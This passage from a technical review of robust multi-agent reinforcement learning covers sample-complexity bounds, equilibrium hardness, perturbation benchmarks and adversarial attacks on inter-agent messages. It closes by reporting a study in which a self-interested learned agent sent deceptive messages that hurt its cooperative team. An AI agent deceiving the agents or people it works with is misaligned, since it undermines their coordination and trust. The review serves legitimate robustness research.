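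Their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, finds a robust CCE for any positive radius from about $S H^6 D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ samples. This bound depends on the sum of the action counts instead of their product, but it applies to a different problem from the original. In Wang's example, the fictitious set gives a value of 0 where the standard set gives 0.25, so the same radius makes agents more cautious. The definition of a CCE also changes, because it averages worst-case values over a random choice of joint policies. Shi, Gai and colleagues note that their bound isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

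Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate uncertainty set for every joint action but use the contamination model. The worst case is then a weighted average of the nominal expected value and the lowest value of any state. In Wang's example, with a contamination level of 0.5, averaging before or after taking the worst case gives 0.25, so ordinary sampling works. Their algorithm needs about $S H^3 D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where the contamination level replaces $\sigma_{\min}$ in $D$. The result covers every level from 0 to 1, provided all agents use the same one. The lower bound has the largest $A_i$ instead of the sum but otherwise matches, so the algorithm is optimal up to a factor no larger than the number of agents.

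Wang keeps the standard total-variation balls. In each state, the agents repeatedly play a one-step game, each drawing an action from its current strategy. The learner then queries the simulator $n$ times for the joint action they chose. Each agent uses this shared batch and its own radius to compute its worst case, then shifts its strategy towards actions that have done well. The final policy picks one round at random and uses the strategies from that round, so the agents need a shared random draw.

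The batch reduces the bias that makes a single sample unusable. Wang proves that the bias is at most the spread of the next-step values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states there are. If the values differ by up to 10, a batch of 2,500 keeps the bias to 0.1. The algorithm finds a robust CCE for any radii from 0 to 1, using about

$$\frac{S\,A_*H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, where $A_*$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. The number of agents enters only through a logarithm. However, both the number of rounds and the batch size grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for DR-NVI.

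In the ten-agent example, Wang's bound is about $4.9\times10^{13}$, a third of DR-NVI's. DR-NVI's bound is smaller with nine agents, or with ten agents and $\varepsilon=0.5$. With 20 agents, Wang's is about 30 million times smaller than DR-NVI's. These comparisons leave out constants, which are large. Wang's exact formula for the number of queries gives about $1.1\times10^{18}$ for ten agents with a 1% chance of failure. A simulator that produced a billion transitions per second would need 36 years.

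### Offline data, online play and large state spaces

Without a generative model, the learner can't choose which transitions to observe. Wang describes an offline bound that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts times a coefficient that measures how well the dataset covers deviations by single agents. This coefficient is defined over joint actions, so the bound is useful only if the dataset includes the relevant combinations of actions.

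Before the three methods above, an online algorithm by Ma and colleagues (2023) avoided the product for standard uncertainty sets, but only when the sets were small. Jiao and Li report that one of its guarantees requires a radius of at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, which is 0.000016 for 100 states, 25 steps and $\varepsilon=1$.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows why larger sets are difficult online. A worst-case model may lead to states that agents never reach in the training environment, so playing there doesn't teach them what to do in those states. In one such game, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. In another game without this problem, regret still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of joint actions. Wang points out that this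 lower bound concerns Nash equilibria, so it doesn't rule out learning a CCE with less regret.

MORNAVI, the algorithm of Farhat and colleagues, computes worst-case values from an estimated model of the environment and adds a bonus that encourages agents to try joint actions they have rarely taken. The required number of episodes still grows with the number of joint actions. When the uncertainty set is a total-variation ball, MORNAVI's guarantee can hold only under conditions that exclude games like the first example.

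All these methods store a separate entry for every state. Zheng and Lin (2025) replaced the table with linear functions of features of the state and joint action, but their online bound still depends on the number of joint actions in the tabular case. They also assume that the lowest possible value is zero, so agents know the worst state's value without visiting it.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) gives each agent its own $d$ features, which depend only on the state and that agent's action. The agent's average rewards and nominal transition probabilities must be linear in these features whatever policies the other agents follow. With a generative model and the fictitious set, the algorithm needs about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, regardless of the number of states. For ten features, 25 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, this is $3.8\times10^{15}$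 samples. In the 100-state example, a full table corresponds to 500 features and about $4.8\times10^{20}$ samples, so the method makes sense only when a few features describe the environment well.

Gai and Shi also have an online algorithm, but its agents must play in environments from the uncertainty set that approximate the worst case, not only in the training environment. The learner must therefore be able to create these near-worst-case conditions, which may be possible in a simulator but usually isn't on a real road or power grid.

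The table compares the main results. For the online methods, the fourth column describes how the regret grows.

| Result | Uncertainty set and radius | Data access | Equilibrium | Dependence on actions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI (Shi and colleagues) | Total variation for each joint action, any positive radius | Generative model | Nash, CE, CCE | Product | Equal sampling of all joint actions |
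| Robust-Q-FTRL (Shi, Gai and colleagues) | Fictitious total variation, any positive radius | Generative model | CCE, defined differently | Sum | Agents average over others' actions before taking the worst case |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination for each joint action, any level | Generative model | CCE; Nash in two-player zero-sum games | Sum | Same level for all agents |
| MORNAVI (Farhat and colleagues) | Total variation or KL for each joint action, positive radius | Online | Nash, CE, CCE | Square root of product | For total variation, no unlearnable worst-case states |
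| Zheng and Lin | Total variation for each joint action | Online | CCE | Product, for a table | Linear features of joint actions; lowest value zero |
| Gai and Shi | Fictitious total variation | Generative model, or online in near-worst-case environments | CCE | Largest action set, to a power, for a table | Linear features for each agent |
| Wang | Total variation for each joint action, any radius | Generative model | CCE | Largest action set | Known rewards |

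Several of these papers claim to break the curse of multiagency, but only Wang does so with DR-NVI's uncertainty set and definition of a CCE, and without restricting the set's radius.

### Computing the equilibrium

Sample complexity doesn't measure computing time. DR-NVI can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in each state by linear programming, which takes polynomial time in the size of the game. But with ten agents, each linear program has 9,765,625 unknowns, one for each joint action. Wang's repeated play avoids listing the joint actions.

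Nash equilibria are harder to compute. Finding one in a general two-player game is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Two-player zero-sum games are normally an exception, since linear programming solves them. But McMahan and colleagues prove that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for a two-player zero-sum game with one state and one step, when the rewards are uncertain and each joint action has its own range of possible rewards.

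Their proof rewrites any two-player game as a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards. Suppose a joint action gives the players 3 and 1 in the original game. Subtracting 5 from all payoffs turns these into −2 and −4 without changing the equilibria. In the new game, player 1's reward for this joint action can be anything from −2 to 4, and player 2 receives its negative. Each player plans for its worst case, which is −2 for player 1 and −4 for player 2. Repeating this for every joint action, with a large enough constant subtracted, reproduces the original game. An efficient method for robust zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player game efficiently. McMahan and colleagues extend the result to uncertain transitions in games with two states and two steps.

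The construction depends on ranges of different widths. If the joint action above had payoffs of 0 and 0, its range would run from −5 to 5 instead of −2 to 4. When every range has the same width and the nominal reward is at its centre, the worst case lowers all of a player's payoffs by the same amount, so the players face an ordinary zero-sum game again.

### Robustness as regularisation

McMahan and colleagues explain which reward uncertainties are easy by rewriting them as penalties on the policies. For a one-step game with two players, let $r_i^*$ be player $i$'s table of nominal rewards and $\mathcal U_i$ the set of possible tables. The worst-case reward is

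$$\min_{r\in\mathcal U_i}\ \pi_i^{\top}r\,\pi_{-i}=\pi_i^{\top}r_i^*\,\pi_{-i}-\Omega_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy and $\Omega_i$ is the most that reward errors can take away on average. Both sides are equal for every pair of policies, which is why the robust and the penalised game have the same equilibria. The same argument works backwards through a game with many steps if the uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular. Unlike a smoothness penalty, $\Omega_i$ doesn't compare an agent's responses to different observations.

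If $\Omega_1$ is the sum of one term that depends only on player 1's policy and another that depends only on player 2's, player 1 can ignore the second term, which it can't change. If the same is true for player 2, the penalised game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. McMahan and colleagues prove that this game can be solved in polynomial time if the terms are strongly convex and easy to compute. Their examples include sets for which the penalty is a norm of the player's own policy. A penalty that multiplies the two policies together can encode an arbitrary game, as in the hardness proof.

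The equivalence also covers the entropy bonus that many reinforcement learning algorithms use to keep policies random. The bonus adds $-\tau\log\pi_i(a_i)$ to the reward for action $a_i$, where $\tau$ sets its size, so an action's effective reward falls as the agent uses it more often. The corresponding uncertainty set changes with the policy, so the protection is weaker than a guarantee against a fixed set of environments.

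With uncertain transitions, the penalty depends on future values as well as on the policies, and the polynomial-time results of McMahan and colleagues don't cover this case. Robust equilibria are still easy to learn for some transition sets. Jiao and Li's algorithm also finds robust Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, with the same number of samples as for a CCE. Under contamination, the lowest future value has the same weight in every joint action's value. If both players use the same contamination level, their worst-case values add up to the same constant in every state, so the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game.

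### Tables and neural networks

Most of these bounds are proportional to the number of states, which makes them too large to be useful for tasks like cooperative navigation. Three agents have 12 position and velocity coordinates in total, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives $20^{12}\approx4\times10^{15}$ states, even with fixed landmarks. The theorems also don't cover Dec-POMDPs or agents with falsified observations. Gai and Shi remove the dependence on the number of states, but their method needs suitable features in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own.

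Neural methods such as R-MADDPG make none of these assumptions and have no comparable guarantee. They can work with far less data than the bounds suggest, because an upper bound must hold for every game in its class and a particular task may be much easier. PPAD-hardness likewise concerns the hardest games. It doesn't apply to a team whose members share one reward and one uncertainty set, since their interests don't conflict. Such a team may still have to search through many joint actions.

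The equivalence with regularisation comes closest to current practice, because developers already train networks with entropy bonuses. But it concerns exact equilibria, and a trained network may be far from one. Checking whether it is would require training a new policy for each agent against its fixed teammates under that agent's worst-case model, and failing to find a better policy wouldn't prove none exists.

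## Whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another

Most defences prepare a team for one kind of disturbance, such as false observations or a wrong environment model. A deployed team may meet several kinds, and its developers may not know which to expect. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments to test whether a team that copes with one disturbance also copes with others.

### Eighteen tasks and 13 disturbances

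Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO for teams whose agents differ. Six of the 18 tasks involved a pair of robot hands, for example stacking blocks or catching a thrown object. Another six involved groups of quadrotors, three involved traffic, and three involved voltage control by 6 to 38 solar inverters. All the tests ran in simulation, although Li and colleagues call the environments "real-world", and they left out the one traffic task based on an actual city's road network.

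The teams trained without disturbances and then faced 13 types:

- Six types affect observations. Gaussian noise, a greedy gradient attack or a learned attacker targets either all agents with a budget of 0.1 or one agent with a budget of 0.2.
- Six types affect actions. A random, greedy or learned harmful policy replaces the agent's own policy, with probability 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one. (For the learned policy on one agent, the appendix gives a probability of 1, which would be a much stronger attack.)
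- One type changes the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. The result is the worst of 50 randomly sampled environments.

Fifty samples have a 92% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of environments, but only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%. Some of the sampled parameters, such as the collision penalty, change the score without changing how the quadrotors fly.

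None of the 13 types is a message attack, although the paper describes the traffic agents as using messages from their neighbours.

The total of 82,620 comes from 3,060 trained teams (18 tasks, 34 training configurations and 5 random seeds), each evaluated in 27 ways. One evaluation had no disturbance, 13 measured performance during a disturbance, and 13 measured recovery afterwards.

### Robustness and resilience

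Li and colleagues call performance during a disturbance robustness and recovery after it resilience. In their example of a power grid, robustness is how well the grid keeps working during an earthquake, and resilience is how well it returns to normal afterwards. They define the two as

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad
J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

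The robustness episode starts in an ordinary state $s_0$, and the disturbance $u$ continues throughout. The resilience episode starts after the disturbance has ended, in a state $s_u$ that it caused.

Two quadrotor tasks show that a team can be robust or resilient without being both. In the first, an attacker slightly altered what two quadrotors observed. They flew to roughly the right places but couldn't hold their positions. Once the attack stopped, they reached their goals normally, so the team was resilient but not robust. In the second, the environment contained more and larger obstacles. The quadrotors still reached their shared goal, with minor collisions, so the team was robust. It was not resilient, because when the quadrotors started unusually close to the goal with no disturbance, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. The appendix seems to swap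 the labels of the two cases.

The resilience test may miss lasting effects on an agent's memory. It begins a new episode, which probably clears that memory, whereas a real agent's memory would still contain the false observations from the attack. Most of the teams in the study had no memory, so this limitation matters mainly when applying the measure elsewhere.

### How much carries over

Li and colleagues put the results of all tasks on a common scale and calculated how strongly performance under one type of disturbance correlates with performance under another. A high correlation means that teams that do well under one type tend to do well under the other.

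Correlations between disturbances of different types (observation, action and environment) were significantly lower than correlations within the observation and action groups, both for robustness ($F(2,153)=9.53$, $p<0.001$) and for resilience ($F(2,153)=14.51$, $p<0.001$). These statistics imply that the grouping explains about 11% of the variation in the correlations for robustness and 16% for resilience. Correlations also differed between disturbances of all agents and disturbances of one agent, but that grouping explains only about 3% and 5% of the variation ($F(1,142)=4.36$ and $7.00$, both $p<0.05$).

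Li and colleagues describe the groups as "uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim than these tests support, because a lower correlation can still be well above zero. The tests also seem to include the same correlations more than once. Thirteen types form 78 distinct pairs, but the first test's degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations. The second test's imply 144, the number in a full 12-by-12 table, including each type's correlation with itself. With each pair counted once, the difference between attacks on all agents and on one agent might no longer be significant. That comparison also changes both the number of agents attacked and the budget, which doubles when only one agent is attacked.

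Since none of these teams had trained against a disturbance, the correlations don't directly show whether a defence against one disturbance works against another, but other results do. Li and colleagues point to EIR-MAPPO, an earlier method whose teams trained against harmful actions but remained vulnerable to false observations. In Lee and colleagues' eight-marine battle, training against FGSM protected a team well against FGSM but much less against the Wolfpack attack on actions, although the team still withstood Wolfpack better than ordinary QMIX did.

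The choice of algorithm had a similar effect. Overall, the three algorithms were about equally robust, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. MADDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training, which plausibly explains its advantage. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage to their centralised critics, but MADDPG has centralised critics too, so the reason remains unclear.

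### Good cooperation as protection

Li and colleagues found that teams that performed very well without disturbances also tended to be robust to mild ones, but this became less true as disturbances got stronger. For each type of disturbance, they compared the average loss of performance with the correlation between undisturbed and disturbed performance. The larger the loss, the weaker that correlation. The strength of this relationship was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (both $p<0.001$). These figures describe how loss relates to the correlation, not how strongly undisturbed performance correlates with robustness or resilience.

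Part of the pattern is almost unavoidable. Suppose two teams score 100 and 90 without a disturbance. If a mild disturbance lowers each score by 2 to 5 points, the first team must stay ahead. If a strong one lowers each score by 20 to 70 points, the order depends mainly on how well each team withstands it.

Action disturbances fitted the pattern poorly, with a relationship of only 0.37 for robustness ($p=0.19$). This figure rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues excluded MADDPG, whose teams withstood attacks on single agents unusually well. Because they excluded MADDPG after seeing the results, the higher figure is weaker evidence than the others.

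### Hyperparameters and comparisons between defences

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as network size or the learning rate. Li and colleagues varied 15 of them, one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had a larger effect than changing the algorithm ($p<0.001$).

Giving the critics a higher learning rate than the policy networks improved results on average across the tasks, as did using Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU as the activation function. Two popular techniques made results worse: generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. Sharing one policy network among all agents also reduced performance on average, but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike.

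These recommendations don't hold everywhere. In a simulated running robot outside the main study, switching off GAE cut MAPPO's reward from 19,273 to 6,629. Li and colleagues also found that when settings were combined, the individual gains from Leaky ReLU and from switching off GAE no longer predicted better results.

Li and colleagues then chose the best combination for each task and compared it with the default settings. They repeated the comparison with ERNIE, the smoothness penalty of Bukharin and colleagues, reusing the settings chosen for the plain algorithms.

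| Average gain from tuning | Undisturbed performance | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain algorithms | 52.60% | 34.78% | 60.34% |
| ERNIE | 89.43% | 65.83% | 82.96% |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues selected the settings using the same measures they reported. Early stopping has the same problem. It keeps the saved version of a team with the highest total for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience, so the test disturbances affect which version is kept. On average, early stopping raised robustness by 13.62% and the other two measures by less than 3%. The ERNIE row is more convincing because the settings came from different training runs, though on the same tasks.

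The percentages also appear to be relative to the default team's improvement over an untrained team. If an untrained team earns −100, a default team −90 and a tuned team −85, the tuned team's gain is 5/10, or 50%. Under a strong attack, the default team may barely beat an untrained one, which would make even a small change look large.

Even with these reservations, tuning made enough difference to affect comparisons between published defences. If researchers tune their own method carefully and run the others at default settings, their method may win because of its settings. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tuning runs, choose the settings on one set of disturbances and test them on another. It would also report performance without disturbances, since a better-trained team can look more robust because it starts from a higher level, as ERNIE did against COMA in the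 traffic-light tests.

The averages in the table don't show whether ERNIE still beats the plain algorithms when both are well tuned. The study also doesn't include value-based methods such as QMIX, which many of the StarCraft comparisons rely on.

### Training for two disturbances at once

If robustness to one disturbance carries over poorly to others, developers can train a team against several. They can prepare it for disturbances that occur one at a time or for disturbances that occur together. If $\mathcal U_1$ contains the possible observation errors and $\mathcal U_2$ the possible action errors, the first option covers $\mathcal U_1\cup\mathcal U_2$. The second is harder because it covers every combination in $\mathcal U_1\times\mathcal U_2$.

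Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, attempted the second goal for pairs of disturbances. They used curriculum learning, which begins with an easy version of a task and makes it harder as the learner improves. The agents first trained without noise. Whenever they succeeded, the algorithm raised the noise in one quantity and then in the other, skipping levels the agents could already handle. The algorithm built on R-MADDPG, and the noise affected rewards, observations or actions.

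In cooperative navigation with one kind of noise, the team could still learn at reward noise levels up to 47 with the curriculum, compared with 9 without it. For observation noise, the limit rose from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1. The benefit was smaller for action noise. At a level of 2.2, the success rate was 100% with the curriculum and 78% without it. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, since a team that works through many noise levels has probably trained for longer than one trained at a single level.

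Combining reward and observation noise lowered the limit to 29 for rewards and about 0.7 for observations. Combining reward and action noise did not lower the limit for either. The next table shows how often a team trained on both observation and action noise covered all the landmarks.

| Observation noise | No action noise | Action noise 1 | Action noise 2 | Action noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
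| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 80% | 60% | 26% |

The team succeeded 93% and 96% of the time when it faced the strongest noise of each kind separately. If the two kinds caused failures independently, it would succeed about 89% of the time under both together. It succeeded only 26% of the time, so relying on separate tests would have badly overestimated its performance.

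Agrawal and colleagues did not report results for all three kinds together, because combining them made learning difficult and reduced final robustness. They also did not vary the transition probabilities. All the noise was random, so the results provide little evidence about combined attacks.

Theory offers no guarantee for the combined problem either. Agrawal and colleagues define a robust Nash equilibrium for games where states, actions, rewards and transitions are all uncertain, but leave open whether it exists. It can't exist in every such game, because Han and colleagues showed that games with only false observations, which are a special case, may have no equilibrium that holds from every state.

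### Failures without any disturbance

A team can also fail when nothing is wrong with its observations, actions or environment. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting states from which an undisturbed team does badly. Running every candidate episode is expensive, so their method, DisQ, first checks whether the agents expect similar returns. Agents that share one reward should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents,

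$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|,$$

and runs the episode only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the values in 25 trial episodes.

Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its reward would rank in roughly the lowest 5% of randomly chosen episodes. They combined DisQ with random sampling and with a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting positions that led to the worst results. In a task where one agent must tell another which landmark to visit, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. When each agent had its own network, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes.

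Results were mixed in cooperative navigation with three agents. When each agent had its own network, adding DisQ to random sampling raised the failure rate from 5% to 8.4%, but genetic search without DisQ reached 13%. When all agents shared one network, DisQ lowered the rate to 3.4%, while genetic search alone reached 20.7%.

DisQ misses failures that develop later. With two agents and separate networks, only 22% of the failures in cooperative navigation began with a large disagreement, and another 60% showed one later in the episode. In a zombie-fighting game, most failures never showed one. A low reward also doesn't prove that coordination failed, since one agent may have acted badly. Collisions occurred in 48% of the failures in the two-agent test, but also in 22% of the other episodes.

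DisQ complements Li and colleagues' tests, which disturb the team or start it in states that a disturbance caused. If a team fails under attack, developers can rerun the episode from the same starting state without the attack to see whether it would have failed anyway. However, DisQ doesn't work directly with MAPPO, whose agents normally share one critic and so can't disagree, or with MADDPG, whose critics evaluate joint actions. It may not suit QMIX either, because QMIX's individual Q-values need to estimate the team's return well only when combined.

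## Why attacks on messages are a different problem

Li, Mao and colleagues did not include attacks on messages in their tests. More generally, *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), finds that researchers have paid less attention to weaknesses in communication than to attacks on states and actions. This might not matter much if an attack on messages were just a kind of attack on observations, and there is a good argument that it is.

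### A message as one more policy input

A policy network receives numbers, and it makes no difference to the network whether they come from a sensor or a teammate. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, concede this point. (Several of them had also developed PA-AD.) In their model, agent $i$ acts on its own history $h_i$ and on one message from each of its $N-1$ teammates, so its policy input is

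$$x_i=\big(h_i,\ (m_{j\to i})_{j\neq i}\big).$$

If each message contains $d$ numbers, an attacker who alters $C$ messages changes at most $dC$ coordinates of $x_i$. Sun and colleagues therefore compare a message attack to an $\ell_0$ attack that can change only certain coordinates. In cooperative navigation, replacing agent 2's message (0, 0.6) with (−0.8, 0) changes both numbers, so it uses an $\ell_0$ budget of two.

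This comparison can be taken further than they take it. If the perturbation set contains every input that differs from the true one in at most $C$ messages, the attacker chooses a false report from a set, just as in the state-adversarial Markov game. A game with attacks on states can also be recast as one with attacks on messages. In Han and colleagues' two-state game, suppose neither agent can see the state, and each has a helper who sees it and sends it by radio. An attacker who can replace these messages has exactly the power of the adversaries in the original game. So games with message attacks may also have no joint policy that is best from every starting state.

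The reduction is correct but has limited practical value. Without an attack, the agents in Han and colleagues' model would see the full state, so they would have little to tell each other. Teams mostly communicate because each agent sees only part of the state, and Han and colleagues' theorems don't cover that case. The reduction also doesn't specify which false inputs are realistic, and most of the defences described so far work only if the changes to the inputs are small.

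### One replaced message

Suppose four teammates each report 1.0 and the victim averages the reports. If the attacker can change every report by at most 0.1, the average also changes by at most 0.1. If the attacker can instead replace one report with 9.0, the average becomes

$$\frac{1+1+1+9}{4}=3.0.$$

The attacker can produce any average $v$ by sending $4v-3$. These numbers are invented, but Sun and colleagues describe the same weakness in an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives.

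This agent fails even though its policy is smooth. A change of 1 in one report moves the average by only 0.25. But smoothness limits the response to each unit of change, so it offers little protection when the attacker can change a report by 8. Certified radii have the same limitation, since those obtained by Mu and colleagues cover only very small changes.

Sun and colleagues argue that many realistic attacks involve large numerical changes. An attacker may replace a word in a sentence, add a patch to an image or shift a signal by a few bits. Shifting a binary number by just one place doubles or halves it. In cooperative navigation, changing agent 2's stated destination from landmark 2 to landmark 1 moves the message a distance of 1.0. With a budget of 0.1 per number, the attacker could move the message only to (−0.1, 0.5), which is still much closer to landmark 2.

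An ordinary $\ell_0$ budget allows large changes but doesn't account for which numbers belong together. With a budget of two, the attacker could choose any of the 153 pairs among agent 1's 18 inputs, which include its own position. An attacker who replaces one two-number message has only two pairs to choose from, one for each teammate. A defence against every $\ell_0$ attack would therefore guard against many changes that a message attacker can't make. It also wouldn't exploit the fact that the agent's own sensors are still reliable.

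### Ninety channels for ten agents

If every agent sends a message to every other agent, a team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ channels. Three agents have 6 channels, ten have 90 and twenty have 380. The number of observations grows only in proportion to $N$.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* that the large number of channels makes it harder to find the worst attack. With $N$ agents and messages of $d$ numbers, an attacker who perturbs every channel has to choose $N(N-1)d$ numbers at each step, which is 180 for ten agents and messages of two numbers. Their method, MA3C, divides this task among $N$ cooperating attackers. They also point out that channels usually differ in importance, so a test that attacks only some of them may miss the ones the team depends on. An attacker who can corrupt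 five of the 90 channels between ten agents has 43,949,268 combinations to choose from, compared with 252 for corrupting five of the ten agents.

These counts assume that the attacker can alter each copy of a message separately. If the attacker controls a sender that broadcasts one message to everyone, ten agents produce only ten different messages. An attacker who intercepts individual links could, for example, falsely tell agent 1 that agent 2 is heading for landmark 1, while agent 3 receives the correct message. Agents 2 and 3 then can't detect the attack from the messages they receive.

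### False messages that look normal

An agent could reject a report of 9.0 if positions never exceed 1, but that check wouldn't rule out (−0.8, 0), because agent 2 would send the same message whenever it was heading for landmark 1. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that a misleading message can have the same form as a true one and make sense.

The sender's behaviour may not reveal the attack either. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that joins a team and misleads the others through its actions, which works even if the agents don't communicate. Sun and colleagues argue that attacks through actions are easier to notice because the agent whose actions have changed performs worse, while an agent whose messages are intercepted behaves as usual.

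A receiver may still notice that a message contradicts what the sender is doing. In cooperative navigation, agent 1 can see agent 2's position and may notice agent 2 moving towards landmark 2 after announcing landmark 1. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) bases a defence on neighbours' observed actions. However, this check is hardest when the message is about something the receiver can't see, which is also when communication is most useful.

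### How a false message spreads

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, give each agent a message policy as well as an action policy. The message policy,

$$v_i\big(m_i^{\text{out}}\mid h_i,\,m_i^{\text{in}}\big),$$

chooses the agent's outgoing message based on its history and the messages it has received. An honest agent can therefore pass false information on, and Xue and colleagues warn that coordination quickly breaks down as malicious messages spread.

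In an invented example of how this happens, five agents each start with an estimate of 1.0. At every step, they send their estimates to each other, and each agent adopts the average of its own estimate and the four it receives. The attacker replaces a single message to agent 1 with 9.0 and then stops. Agent 1's estimate rises to 2.6, which it sends to its teammates at the next step. All five agents then arrive at 1.32 and stay there.

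The attacker changed one message, but four misleading messages followed on channels the attacker hadn't altered. A budget that counts altered messages doesn't include those four. An observation-attack model can represent the lasting effect only if its state includes the agents' memories and the messages they are about to send.

False observations can spread in the same way. If an attacker makes agent 1 see agent 2 on landmark 1, agent 1 may pass this on to agent 3, whose sensors and channels are working correctly. Encrypting the channel wouldn't help, because agent 1 really did send the message. The disturbances Sun and colleagues consider include false information from faulty sensors.

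### When every message may be false

If the attacker can replace every message at will, communication has no value under the max-min objective. The attacker could send the same meaningless message every time, and the team would then perform like one whose agents never communicate. Its worst-case return therefore can't be higher than the best return without communication, which a team can guarantee by ignoring all its messages. Yuan and colleagues similarly consider robustness to unbounded message changes "almost impossible".

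Suppose a team scores −10 when it trusts true messages, −20 when it ignores all messages and −50 when it trusts false ones. The max-min choice is to ignore all messages, but the team then scores 10 points less than it could have in every episode without an attack. If the attacker is active in a fraction $p$ of episodes, a trusting team scores $-10-40p$ on average, which is better than −20 when $p$ is below 25%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, too, undefended agents under strong attacks sometimes did worse than agents that had never communicated.

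A defence that preserves the benefit of communication therefore has to assume some limit on the attacker. Yuan and colleagues limit the size of each change, while Sun and colleagues allow any change to fewer than half of the messages an agent receives. For their method ADMAC, Liu and colleagues assume that each message has a fixed probability of being replaced by arbitrary content.

These limits describe very different situations. Suppose each of nine incoming messages is false with probability 10%, independently of the others. At least one message is then false in 61% of steps, but a majority (five or more) are false in only about 0.09% of steps. An agent that trusts every message will often be misled, but one that relies on agreement among several senders is much less likely to be.

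### Why model uncertainty does not cover the problem

Robust Markov games protect against a wrong environment model, but a message attack can succeed even when the model is exactly right. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), each agent chooses both an action and a message at every step, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions in the environment. The paper doesn't discuss uncertainty sets, but its definition implies that a false message leaves the true transition probabilities unchanged. For example, if a push moves agent 1 by 0.10 in the simulator, it still does so under attack, but the false message has led the agent to push in the wrong direction.

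One could treat teammates as part of the environment, as Sun and colleagues do when they define one agent's transition probabilities, but the uncertainty set may then have to include every possible model. Under this definition, a false message to agent 2 changes the model that agent 1 faces, just as a false observation would. Suppose the message makes agent 2 push down when it would certainly have pushed up. In a simulator without noise, the two actions lead to different states with certainty, so the total-variation distance between the models is 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible model. By Shi and colleagues' bound, the robust values of any two states then differ by at most one step's maximum reward, which leaves agent 1 with little reason to plan ahead.

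Even this enormous uncertainty set covers only the messages that agent 1's teammates receive. A false message to agent 1 corrupts its own input, but robust Markov games assume that it sees the true state.

Another reply is to treat the communication channel as part of the environment. Liu and colleagues report that Tung and colleagues did this in 2021 for channels with random noise. Changing the channel then changes the transition probabilities, so model uncertainty can in principle describe it. For example, if an attacker replaces each message with probability 0.1, every channel follows a contamination model with $\mu=0.1$.

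However, applying the standard uncertainty set to the whole team is far too pessimistic. If the replacements are independent, all 90 messages in a ten-agent team arrive intact in only $0.9^{90}\approx0.008\%$ of steps, so the contamination level for the complete next state would have to be about 0.99992. At that level, the set also allows almost arbitrary changes to the agents' positions and velocities, although the attacker can change only messages. A set with a separate limit for each channel would describe the attack better. But receivers still wouldn't know which messages their teammates had sent, so the theorems for agents that see the true state wouldn't apply.

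### Early attacks on messages

Harmful messages can appear even when nobody designs an attack. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a cooperative team, then kept its policies fixed while a self-interested agent learned to use the same channel. The agent learned to send messages that hurt the team's performance. When they studied the messages, they found signs of deceptive content.

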